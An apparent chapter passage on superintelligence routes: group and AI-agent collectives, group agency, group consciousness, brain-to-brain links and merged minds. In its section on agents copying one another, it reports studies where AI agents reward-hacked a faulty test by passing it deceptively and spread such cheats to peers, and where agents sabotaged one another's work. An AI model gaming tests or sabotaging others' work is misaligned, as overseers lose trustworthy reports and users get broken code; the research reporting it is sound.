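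Companies and scientific communities can do things that no person can do alone. Nobody could design and build an airliner alone, because nobody lives long enough to learn all the necessary trades. A scientific community can work on a question for two hundred years. The notes to *SRG 4* list developments that made groups smarter in the past, including writing, printing, currency, larger populations and better government. None of them required better brains, and several made it easier to store or exchange information.

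Other abilities don't grow with the size of the group. Adding average players to a chess team won't produce a world champion, and adding authors to a novel may well make it worse. Some work also has to happen one step at a time, because each step depends on the result of the last.

Coordination then uses up part of what the extra members contribute. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Suppose each person spends 1 percent of their time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, keeping up with each colleague. The group's output, measured in full-time workers, is:

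Output = N × (1 − 0.01 × (N − 1))

If each member of a group spends 1 percent of their time on each other member, the group's total output peaks at about 50 people, who together do the work of about 25. A group of 100 does the work of one person, because its members spend 99 percent of their time on one another.

Real organizations avoid this with hierarchies, in which most people deal with only a few others. But information then has to pass through several summaries. If each summary preserves 80 percent of what matters, only about half survives three summaries. A crucial fact that one junior engineer knows may never reach the person making the decision.

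Whether science or a large company counts as superintelligent also depends on how much time it has. In ten years, the world's medical researchers can develop a treatment that no individual could, but in ten minutes with a patient they are no better than the doctor in the room. The case for the internet is even weaker because it can't combine its users' knowledge into one answer. All three outperform one person in many domains, but Bostrom's definition requires doing so in virtually all domains.

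In the example above, cutting the time spent on each colleague from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the best group size to about 500 and its output to that of about 250 workers. AI that reliably told people what they needed to know about one another's work might therefore amplify a large organization more than AI that made each person slightly faster. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion thought that organizations probably couldn't become much more superintelligent than they already are, but that may underestimate the effect of reducing the time spent on coordination.

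### Societies of AI agents

Evans and colleagues expect the next great increase in intelligence to be social, involving billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. They argue that earlier leaps came from new kinds of social organization rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. They report that some AI models trained to reason begin to simulate debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results.

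The historical argument is weaker than it looks. People improved their institutions partly because they could not improve their brains. Developers can improve an AI model directly, and have done so every few months, so the next leap could come from better individual models even if all earlier leaps were social. Evans and colleagues also cite the link between intelligence and group size in primates, but primates that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, which is an improvement in the individual animal.

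Tests show that organizing AI agents into teams can help or hurt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total computing budget. On a financial analysis task, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks, so their advantage may shrink as models improve.

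Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more promising example of specialization. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw and found 266. Separate agents that searched assigned sections found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. The comparison overstates the team's advantage, since about half of its finds were outside those sections. Within them, the two methods used similar amounts of computing per flaw. But the methods had only 12 finds in common, so together they would have found more than either alone.

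AI agents do worse when they have to pool what they know. Anthropic gave all four agents in a group some shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave each agent other facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups often fail at this task in the same way. People can't transfer everything they know to one member of the group, but with AI agents it is often simpler to give one agent all the facts.

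### When agents copy one another

Sharing work helps a group only if good work spreads more easily than bad. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code always failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

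Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat there that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbors' work. In networks without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied a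 cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

These results count against the idea that more interaction by itself produces more intelligence. Agents need a shared record to build on one another's discoveries, but the same record also spreads bad methods. Copying also makes the agents' errors more alike, so if all 256 agents in a network adopt one agent's approach, their work is closer to one attempt than to 256 separate ones.

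Evans and colleagues want agents not only to interact but to work within institutions modeled on courts and markets, with some systems checking others. Vaid's results give this some support. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But when a warning came after the system had already accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated.

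### What people add to a group of machines

People can make an AI group more accurate even if they are worse than it is, provided their mistakes are different enough. Let a be the typical error of the AI group's estimate, h the typical error of a person's, and q the correlation between the two. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives the person some positive weight only if:

q < a/h

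For example, if the person's typical error is one and a half times the group's and q is 0.3, the best weighting reduces the group's error variance by about 13 percent. If the AI improves until the person's error is four times as large, the person helps only if q is below 0.25, and even at q = 0.1 the reduction is only about 2 percent. Human diversity is therefore valuable while people and machines are about equally accurate, but its value falls quickly once the machines are far ahead.

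People can also bring observations and goals that the agents lack. This helps only if the agents use them, and Anthropic's tests suggest that groups of agents often ignore a fact that only one member knows.

Judgment about what is worth making is another candidate. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The newer models combined most of their code, but all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and pacing that didn't account for how fast a human could play. Anthropic concluded that its models had poor taste in games and needed significant human direction. Making one agent the chief executive hardly helped. No version had a human director, so the experiment didn't measure how much one would have improved the games.

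People may also settle conflicts that the agents can't resolve. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They sabotaged one another's work, and some of those that eventually agreed to a truce asked a human to intervene. This was sensible, because only the people who gave the conflicting orders could say which one they meant.

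Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain "in the loop" of such societies, but they expect so many agents that people would have little time for each. A trillion agents would be about 125 for every person alive, and someone who supervised 125 agents over an eight-hour day would have less than four minutes for each. People would have to choose goals, handle exceptions and check samples of the work, and leave almost all of the thinking to the machines.

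## When a group would count as one mind

Billions of people and AI agents could solve problems together without forming a mind. Three claims about such a group are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that it performs well, that it is an agent with its own beliefs and aims, and that it is conscious, meaning that being the group feels like something.

The pooled diagnoses that Zöller and colleagues studied outperformed individual physicians and models, but the pool had no aims of its own. A company does have aims and acts on them, yet it may feel nothing. Having aims or being conscious doesn't guarantee high performance, since many companies pursue clear aims badly and rabbits are probably conscious but not especially intelligent.

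### A group with views its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three company directors must decide whether to launch a new drug, and all agree that they should do so only if it is safe and will sell.

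| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, a company that adopts the majority view on every question accepts both reasons for launching the drug and still refuses to launch it. If every answer about safety and sales were an independent coin flip, a board of three would contradict itself in this way about 9 percent of the time, and a very large board about 25 percent.

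List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give a full and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members and treats all members alike and all questions alike. So a company that has to give reasons and stick to them can't always follow its majority. It could vote only on safety and sales and let those answers decide the launch, but it would then launch a drug that two of its three directors would not launch. If it voted on the launch instead, it would have to declare the drug unsafe or unsellable, against the majority's opinion.

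Either way, the company holds a view that most of its directors reject. Its past commitments may predict its next decision better than a poll of the directors would. List and Pettit therefore treat such a group as an agent, provided it also has aims and can act on them. The company's views still depend entirely on its members and their procedures, but they don't match the members' views on every question.

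Danaher and Petersen (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*) think couples can often sustain this kind of agency for long periods. They are more doubtful about nations, which usually contain too much disagreement.

Agency doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate. Suppose that safety and sales are each equally likely to be good or bad, and that each director independently judges each of them correctly 70 percent of the time. Voting on the two reasons keeps the company's judgments consistent, but it gives the right decision 80.7 percent of the time, about the same as the 80.9 percent from voting directly on the launch. When the directors vote on the reasons, the company launches 61 percent of the drugs it should, instead of 49 percent, but also 13 percent of the drugs it shouldn't, instead of 8 percent.

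### Is the United States conscious?

Materialism is the view that people are made entirely of physical matter, with no soul or other immaterial part. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should accept at least one very large conscious group. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, a being is conscious because its matter is organized in the right way.
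2. Rabbits are conscious, so the right organization doesn't require much intelligence.
3. Aliens that behaved much like us would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
4. Such aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or bodies made of smaller creatures.
5. The United States, considered as one thing with people as its parts, has the kinds of organization that materialists usually consider important, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.
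6. So the United States is probably conscious.

Two imaginary species support the fourth step. "Supersquids" think with their thousand limbs, which can detach and swim off while exchanging light signals. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Both species talk and philosophize as we do. If they are conscious, neither gaps between the parts nor having small animals as parts rules out consciousness.

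For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares the amount of information exchanged within a brain and within the United States. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people with 10^8 light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as communication between people, the total is again 10^14. This comparison is generous to the United States, because a million people watching the same film receive a million copies of the same information. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough and also points to behavior. The country's army goes around mountains, its census counts its own population, and its diplomats report its positions to other countries.

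One objection is that the country isn't integrated enough to be conscious. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that human consciousness depends on fast, synchronized activity that the brain can't maintain with the outside world. Communication between people is far slower. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to cross their brains, and asks why they should count as unconscious if they otherwise behave like us. This reply depends on trusting our opinions about very strange creatures, and Schwitzgebel admits some sympathy with readers who don't trust them.

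Another objection, which David Chalmers suggested but did not endorse, is that the country's clever behavior may come mostly from the cleverness of individual people and only slightly from how they are connected. An official who writes a policy on Iran understands Iran, but no neuron in the official's brain does. Schwitzgebel answers that specialized parts also do much of a brain's work, such as the visual areas that let a rabbit spot a snake. They do, but those areas can do far less than the whole rabbit, while an official can do most of what makes the country look intelligent. So the objection still seems a good reason to doubt the fifth step.

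A more direct response is to deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated such a rule for pain. Giulio Tononi ties consciousness to integrated information and holds that when one integrated system contains another, only the level with the most integration is conscious. Such rules have odd consequences. Ned Block pointed out that if tiny conscious creatures took over the jobs of your neurons, you would be unconscious under Putnam's rule, even though you behaved exactly as before. On Tononi's view, Schwitzgebel argues, a sufficiently complicated election could integrate so much information that one extra mail-in ballot would make every voter lose consciousness.

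Kammerer (2015) defended a more refined principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not rule out consciousness in real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc.

Nobody has a test that could settle this, and Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether the argument supports group consciousness or only means that materialists must explain what the country lacks. Even if the country is conscious, that is little evidence of superintelligence. Schwitzgebel calls it a "rather dumb group entity" and compares its intelligence to a small mammal's.

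### What linked brains have done

*Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to connect rats' brains directly. The researchers implanted electrodes in the touch areas of the brains and connected as many as four animals at a time. The electrodes delivered one of two patterns of electrical pulses, and the researchers used a computer to try to identify the pattern from the rats' brain activity.

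| Task | Linked rats | Individual rats | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two patterns apart | 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Pass a pattern through three rats and back | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Combine two patterns, then identify the result | 45% | 30% | 23% |

In the second task, the computer read the pattern from one rat's brain and stimulated the next rat accordingly. All four readings had to be correct, so a 35 percent success rate implies about 77 percent accuracy at each step. If both patterns were equally likely and equally easy to read, each step carried about 0.22 bits.

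These results don't show that the rats thought together. In the first task, all four received the same pattern, and the computer pooled their responses, giving more weight to the most informative neurons. More neurons gave better answers, much as more thermometers give a better estimate of the temperature. The study also compared the group with typical rats rather than the best one. In another experiment, three rats "forecast" changes in the chance of rain with 41 percent accuracy, but they only carried the signals, and the researchers had written the rule for combining temperature and air pressure.

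In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), three monkeys moved a virtual arm together. Each monkey controlled two of the three dimensions of movement, and their behavior became better coordinated with long training. However, the system only read from the monkeys' brains and sent nothing from one to another.

In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) linked pairs of people so that one could guess what the other had in mind from yes-or-no answers. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) extended this to three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" saw the whole screen, while a "receiver" had to decide whether to rotate a falling block without seeing the gap it should fill.

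A sender chose "rotate" or "don't rotate" by looking at one of two lights flashing at different rates, and sensors on the sender's scalp detected which rate appeared in their brain activity. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head then delivered a pulse. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak one produced no flash. The receiver chose in the same way as the senders, who then saw the result and could send a correction.

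Five groups played 16 rounds each and got 81 percent right on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The software falsified one sender's messages in 10 of the 16 rounds, and receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender. The reliable sender's choices shared 0.336 bits of information with the receiver's, out of a possible 1, and the unreliable sender's shared 0.051. Jiang and colleagues say the small sample inflates these figures by about 0.045 bits. They call this negligible, but it would account for nearly all of the unreliable sender's figure.

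Either sender in BrainNet could see the answer, so one person with a normal screen would probably have done better than the group. BrainNet therefore demonstrated communication but not collective intelligence.

### One bit is not a shared thought

Even as communication, BrainNet was very slow. The senders had 10 seconds to choose, safety rules required 8 seconds between the two pulses, and the receiver needed about 10 more. The reliable sender conveyed 0.336 bits every 28 seconds, or about 0.012 bits per second, roughly a thousandth of the rate of clear speech.

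The corpus callosum, which links the two halves of a single brain, is a far larger link, with 200 to 250 million nerve fibers. If each fiber carried only one bit per second, the total would still be more than ten billion times the rate the reliable sender achieved.

The flash also meant "rotate" only because the researchers had told the receivers so, and a raised hand could have meant the same. The receiver didn't see the gap, share the sender's reasoning or feel the sender's doubt. To share a thought in any stronger sense, the receiver would need to be able to use it as the sender does, for example by noticing what else follows from it.

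Later experiments have sent somewhat richer signals. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) described sending speech sounds through a guinea pig, which served only as a relay. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a review from the same year, described even the more complex applications as transferring only binary information. In 2025, *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* described a person steering two mice with eight possible commands, each carrying at most three bits.

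In another, more striking demonstration, a paralyzed man moved a woman's hand with signals from his brain and felt what she touched (*Man With Brain Implant Controls Another Person's Hand*, 2025). But his signals went to electrodes on her arm, so they moved her hand without conveying his thoughts to her.

### Proposals for merging minds

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers what a much larger connection might do. In one example, an economist could solve a problem using something a physicist knows, but neither knows enough to see that it's relevant. The economist therefore doesn't know what to ask, and the physicist doesn't know what to explain. If their memories were linked, one of them might notice the relevance.

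Sotala and Valpola describe three ways of merging minds. One is to connect two brains directly, probably with at least a million connections. The speech implant described earlier has 256 electrodes, so reaching a million would take about 12 doublings. They expect the connected brains to become a single mind with a single focus of attention, because the corpus callosum appears to do this for the two halves of one brain.

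Another way is to give each person an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain, and then connect the extensions. In Sotala and Valpola's account, each brain area may have several competing interpretations of its input. Signals from other areas favor one of them, so much of the brain settles on the same object at the same time. An exocortex that followed the same rules could influence this competition and be influenced by it. The brain and the device would have to learn what each other's signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or years. They think an exocortex might eventually keep several trains of thought separate while giving all of them access to the same memories.

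The last way is to emulate the brains in software first. Adding a connection between a neuron in Albert's brain and one in Bob's would then be much like adding one within Albert's. Researchers could try a merger on copies and delete the failures, if the copies agreed. But emulating even one human brain is a huge unsolved problem, and most methods considered practical would destroy the original brain by slicing and scanning it.

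Sotala and Valpola say that making enough connections is "merely" a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques. This seems too optimistic for biological brains, because more electrodes don't help if a pattern that means "inflation" in the economist's brain means nothing in the physicist's.

Paul Churchland suggested one of several possible ways around this problem, which is for two brains to learn to communicate as the two halves of one brain do. *When Two Become One* describes his proposal for an implant that would encourage nerve cells to grow into it and would send their activity to another person by microwave. But the halves of a brain develop together and experience the same events, while two adults have spent decades forming different associations.

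With a shared standard for exocortices, each person would need to learn only that standard instead of a separate code for every partner. Connecting each brain to the standard would still be difficult.

Software might also match two brains by the relations between their concepts. If the pattern for "dog" is close to the one for "wolf" and far from the one for "bridge" in both brains, software could use these relations to work out which patterns correspond, even if the patterns themselves look nothing alike. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* (2024) proposes a way to transfer representations without a list of matching examples. Such methods are most promising for things people perceive in similar ways. The kind of idea worth transferring, such as an economist's idea of inflation, may have no close match in a physicist's brain.

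### Split brains and joined twins

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. In experiments, these patients couldn't name an object shown only to the right half of the brain, but could pick it out with the left hand. Sotala and Valpola interpret this as two minds in one head, which would make joining two brains the reverse of the surgery.

However, split-brain patients mostly go about their lives as one person. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Yet they couldn't compare two objects on opposite sides. The patients may have had one mind with divided perception, or two minds that cooperated through their remaining brain connections or cues from their own movements. If experts can't agree on how many minds a split-brain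 patient has, they would probably disagree about two linked brains too.

Craniopagus twins, who are born joined at the head, are the closest natural case to linked brains. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, brain structures that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors have reported that one can sense some of what the other sees or feels. They still have different personalities and preferences, and sometimes disagree. Most of this evidence comes from observation rather than controlled experiments, so it's unclear how much experience they share.

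Danaher and Petersen distinguish "rational unity" (sharing beliefs and aims) from "phenomenological unity" (sharing experiences). Split-brain patients may have a good deal of rational unity but less phenomenological unity, while the Hogan twins seem to be two agents who share some experiences. A link between brains could therefore let people feel each other's pain without making them agree on anything.

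### Should people want to join a hivemind?

Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective mind that visits Earth and offers everyone the choice to merge with it. They argue that accepting could be reasonable because moral opinions have changed greatly over the centuries, so we should be open to the possibility that our attachment to individuality is mistaken too. They also claim that merging has four benefits: closer intimacy, better problem-solving, less selfishness, and a more meaningful life as part of something larger that might never die.

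The argument about problem-solving relies on the fact that science increasingly depends on large teams. But the members of those teams are separate people, so this supports better cooperation, which may not require merging. Merging might also shift selfishness from individuals to the group instead of removing it. A collective that cared equally about all its parts could still treat outsiders badly, as cohesive nations and companies sometimes do.

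Christine Korsgaard argued that each human body needs a single agent, because a body can do only one thing at a time and something has to choose what it does. Tim Christie added that humans are separate organisms and that morality reflects this. Danaher and Petersen reasonably reply that both arguments depend on current technology. They also reject a comparison with communist regimes, which caused great suffering by forcing people to serve the group but never aimed to create a single mind.

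Consent is a harder problem. Danaher and Petersen insist that people must choose to join, and suggest trying moderate forms before taking any irreversible step. They compare complete merging to voluntary euthanasia, since the individual would no longer exist. But each step could change what a person wants, so someone who would have refused the last step at the start might later accept it, and a right to leave would not protect them if they no longer wanted to use it.

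Competition could also weaken consent. Sotala and Valpola point out that if merged minds did better in the job market, everyone else would be under pressure to merge. They ask whether forcing someone to merge would amount to murder and whether the new mind would have to keep its members' contracts. Secrets that friends had confided in one member would also become known to the other members without those friends' consent.

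### Would one mind be more capable?

Merging would help most with problems like the economist's, where the answer depends on facts that people don't know they should share. A merged mind would have all the facts in one place, as did the single AI agent that outperformed groups in Anthropic's tests.

A group that merged into one mind could do worse at tasks that depend on independence. If the 50 people searching for a proof in the earlier example became one mind that made a single attempt, that mind would need a 92 percent chance of success to do as well. Several trains of thought with shared memories would allow more attempts, but the attempts would probably be similar. Averaging estimates would also help much less, because it depends on errors that differ.

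A merged mind may also have trouble knowing where its ideas came from. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tested this with pairs of copies of two small language models. Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. For example, one copy might read an instruction to put speed first, and the other an instruction to put reliability first. One copy then read the other's internal record of its card directly, rather than as text.

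The copy that received the record could always report a fact that only its partner's card contained. But when asked which priority it had been given, it named its partner's in about half of its answers, although the record included the partner's name. It never made this error without the link. Placing the partner's record before the copy's own, instead of at the same positions, cut these errors to 5 percent in one model but only to 43 percent in the other. Asking the models whether someone else's memory had been inserted didn't help, because they answered yes about as often when the memory was a copy of their own.

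These were small models with no training in using such a link, and human brains may keep track of sources better. Still, the error would be serious in a merged group, whose members could easily count a rumor twice because one had got it from the other, a mistake known as correlation neglect. In Xu's experiment, when the partner sent a signed message in ordinary text instead, the receiving copy never mistook the partner's priority for its own.

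A group could try to get both benefits by having its members work separately before linking, much as the physicians in the diagnosis study committed to their answers before anyone combined them. The group would need to record each member's judgment before linking, because the members might not be able to tell afterwards which judgments had been their own.

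## Is amplifying humans easier than building AI?

In 1993, Vinge thought that amplifying humans was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. By late 2026, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics from a single prompt, while people with linked brains had managed to send each other only one yes-or-no choice at a time. Vinge's argument was reasonable, but it was wrong in an unexpected way.

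### Vinge's premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building an intelligent mind, and every human brain contains the solution.
2. Extending a mind that works is easier than finding out how it works and then building another.
3. So amplification is an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

Even if amplifying humans is easier than building AI, it may not happen first, because it can involve long waits. Choosing an embryo by its genetic score is much easier than training a leading AI model, but the child takes about 20 years to grow up.

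Vinge also offered some support from biology, which he admitted was partly conjecture. Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that life began as an addition to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution. Cairns-Smith's theory is an awkward example for Vinge because in it organic molecules eventually took over and no longer needed the crystals. By analogy, a partnership between people and computers might end with the computers alone.

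### Where the argument failed

The first premise is mostly true but less useful than it sounds. Evolution produced a working brain, but we have no instructions for changing it. Engineers can decode attempted speech from brain activity, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to give someone an idea. Algernon's law also suggests that few easy improvements remain.

Vinge's second premise, that AI developers would have to work out "what we really are" before they could build a machine to match us, has held up less well. The developers of language models skipped that step, because their training methods don't require a theory of how the people who wrote the text were thinking. The model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of these predictions, further training rewards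 good answers and successful solutions.

Bostrom came closer to predicting this in an article for The Conversation, where he wrote that massive amounts of hardware could partly substitute for mathematical insight. He considered this an undesirable way to build AI because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

The first premise therefore turned out to favor AI more than amplification. Human writing records much of the knowledge that evolution and thousands of years of culture have produced, and text is far easier to copy than a brain. Developers did build on human minds, much as Vinge recommended, but they used human writing instead of amplifying people.

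This was hard to predict in 1993. Vinge described a workshop the year before at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. He also expected the software to be so difficult that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. People could already think, so improving their tools seemed much more likely to succeed.

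Amplifying humans was easier for a long time. For at least 25 years after Vinge's essay, a person with a computer could do most intellectual work far better than a computer alone. But this kind of amplification never came close to superintelligence. Three of Vinge's four routes to superintelligence depended on better computer hardware, but some benefited from it more than others. An AI can use all the extra computing power for thinking, whereas a person with a faster computer still thinks at the same speed.

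### The advantages of digital minds

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) writes that Bostrom considered AI the most plausible route to superintelligence because he thought digital minds would eventually have "enormous" advantages in hardware and software.

One advantage of computers over brains is speed. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles. This comparison exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because a language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. Signal speed is a fairer comparison. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 120 meters per second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimeters long. Light travels about 375 kilometers in that time, so a computer could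 fill many buildings and still have shorter internal delays than a brain.

Copying is probably more important. Training a thousand human experts means raising and educating a thousand people. Once a company has trained one AI model, it can run a thousand copies for the cost of the computing, and anything it adds to the model is available to all of them. The copies share the same mistakes, but that matters much less when they do a thousand separate jobs than when their guesses are averaged.

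Digital minds are also easier to edit than human brains. A developer can change a model, test it overnight and go back to the earlier version if the change makes it worse, but a surgeon can't return a brain to its earlier state. AI developers routinely try many different changes and keep only the best result, which would be unethical to do with people.

The skull limits a human's memory and processing power, but a company can add more of both to a machine. Bostrom said in The Conversation that the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, "however far enhanced".

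Bostrom doubted in his book that a brain implant would give people the same advantages. Extra information is of little use, he argued, unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improve too, and those parts make up almost all of the brain. An implant that did all their work would be an AI that replaced the brain, and anyone who could build one would have no reason to put it inside a person's head. This is a strong argument against implants as a route to the highest levels of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out more modest implants, such as a device that makes arithmetic effortless.

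Brundage also reports several doubts about Bostrom's picture. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argued that "intelligence" is just a name for skill at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the others. His argument is a reason to expect many competing AI systems, but not to expect that humans will keep up with them.

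Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has suggested that thinking better might become exponentially harder beyond some point, for machines as well as brains. That would strengthen the case for amplifying humans, because AI would then be about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge, and people might get that access too. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that if there is such a point, it isn't at the level of a typical mathematician. It could still be somewhat higher, since AI may have succeeded through speed and breadth of knowledge. Even then, AI would be much cheaper to copy than an enhanced person.

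### The routes compared

The table compares pure AI with the other routes. It includes whole brain emulation, which would begin with a human mind but have most of the advantages of a digital one.

| Route | Time per improvement cycle | Cost of another copy | Ceiling | Ability to improve itself | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure AI | Months | Computing | Unknown, but hardware can grow | Growing | Solves open problems in mathematics; weaker at inventing research methods |
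| Human-AI teams | Months for the AI, years for the person | Another trained person | Depends on how much work stays human | Good, but mostly through the AI | Better than people alone; on average worse than the better partner |
| Genetic enhancement | About 20 years or more | Another child | Possibly above anyone who has lived | Once per generation | Small predicted gains; no selected child has grown up |
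| Brain-computer interfaces | Years | Another operation | The brain's own speed and understanding | Slow, because of surgery and trials | Restored communication; no sign of better reasoning |
| Groups of people | Months to years | More people and more coordination | Communication and shared errors | Through better institutions | Outperform individuals on many tasks |
| Merged minds | Unknown | Another person to connect | Unknown | Unknown | Very simple signals between brains |
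| Whole brain emulation | Probably months, once it exists | Computing | Similar to AI | Good, by editing copies | No emulation of a human brain |

The time per improvement cycle probably matters most, because improvements compound. Suppose an AI becomes 10 percent better at research every six months, while genetic enhancement makes each generation of people twice as good as the last. After 20 years, the AI has gone through 40 cycles and is about 45 times better (1.1^40), while people have gone through one cycle and are twice as good. The AI's gains might shrink as the easy improvements run out, but it could fall far short of that figure and still be ahead.

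Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as a fraction:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies some of the effort itself, each improvement increases the effort behind the next. Bostrom used the term "crossover point" for the stage at which the system supplies most of the effort. According to Brundage, the researcher Katja Grace doubted that reaching this point would necessarily cause rapid growth, because she had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster.

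There is now some direct evidence about AI's contribution to its own improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying surveys and internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

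The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Still, no comparable evidence exists for the other routes. For example, nobody has measured an enhanced person speeding up the next round of enhancement.

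### How much a person slows down a fast machine

A human-AI team could use most of AI's advantages, but Amdahl's law limits its speed. To see how, take a project that people alone finish in one unit of time. A fraction h of that time goes on work that has to stay human, and a machine does everything else s times as fast. The human part still takes h, and the machine's part now takes (1 − h)/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

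Total speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As the machine gets faster, (1 − h)/s shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/h, which is 10 when h = 0.1.

For example, a project might take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. If a person still does 200 hours of the work and a machine does the rest a thousand times as fast, the machine needs 1.8 hours. The whole project then takes 201.8 hours, so it is finished 9.9 times as fast, and the machine is idle for 99 percent of that time. To finish the project a thousand times as fast, the person would have to spend less than two hours on it.

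Human enhancement becomes more valuable as the machine gets faster. If the person in this example worked twice as fast, the speedup would rise from 9.9 to about 19.6. When the machine was no faster than a person, the same enhancement would have saved only 5 percent of the time. But the case for enhancement is weakened by an alternative that requires only a better AI model: handing half of the remaining human work to the machine also raises the speedup to about 19.6.

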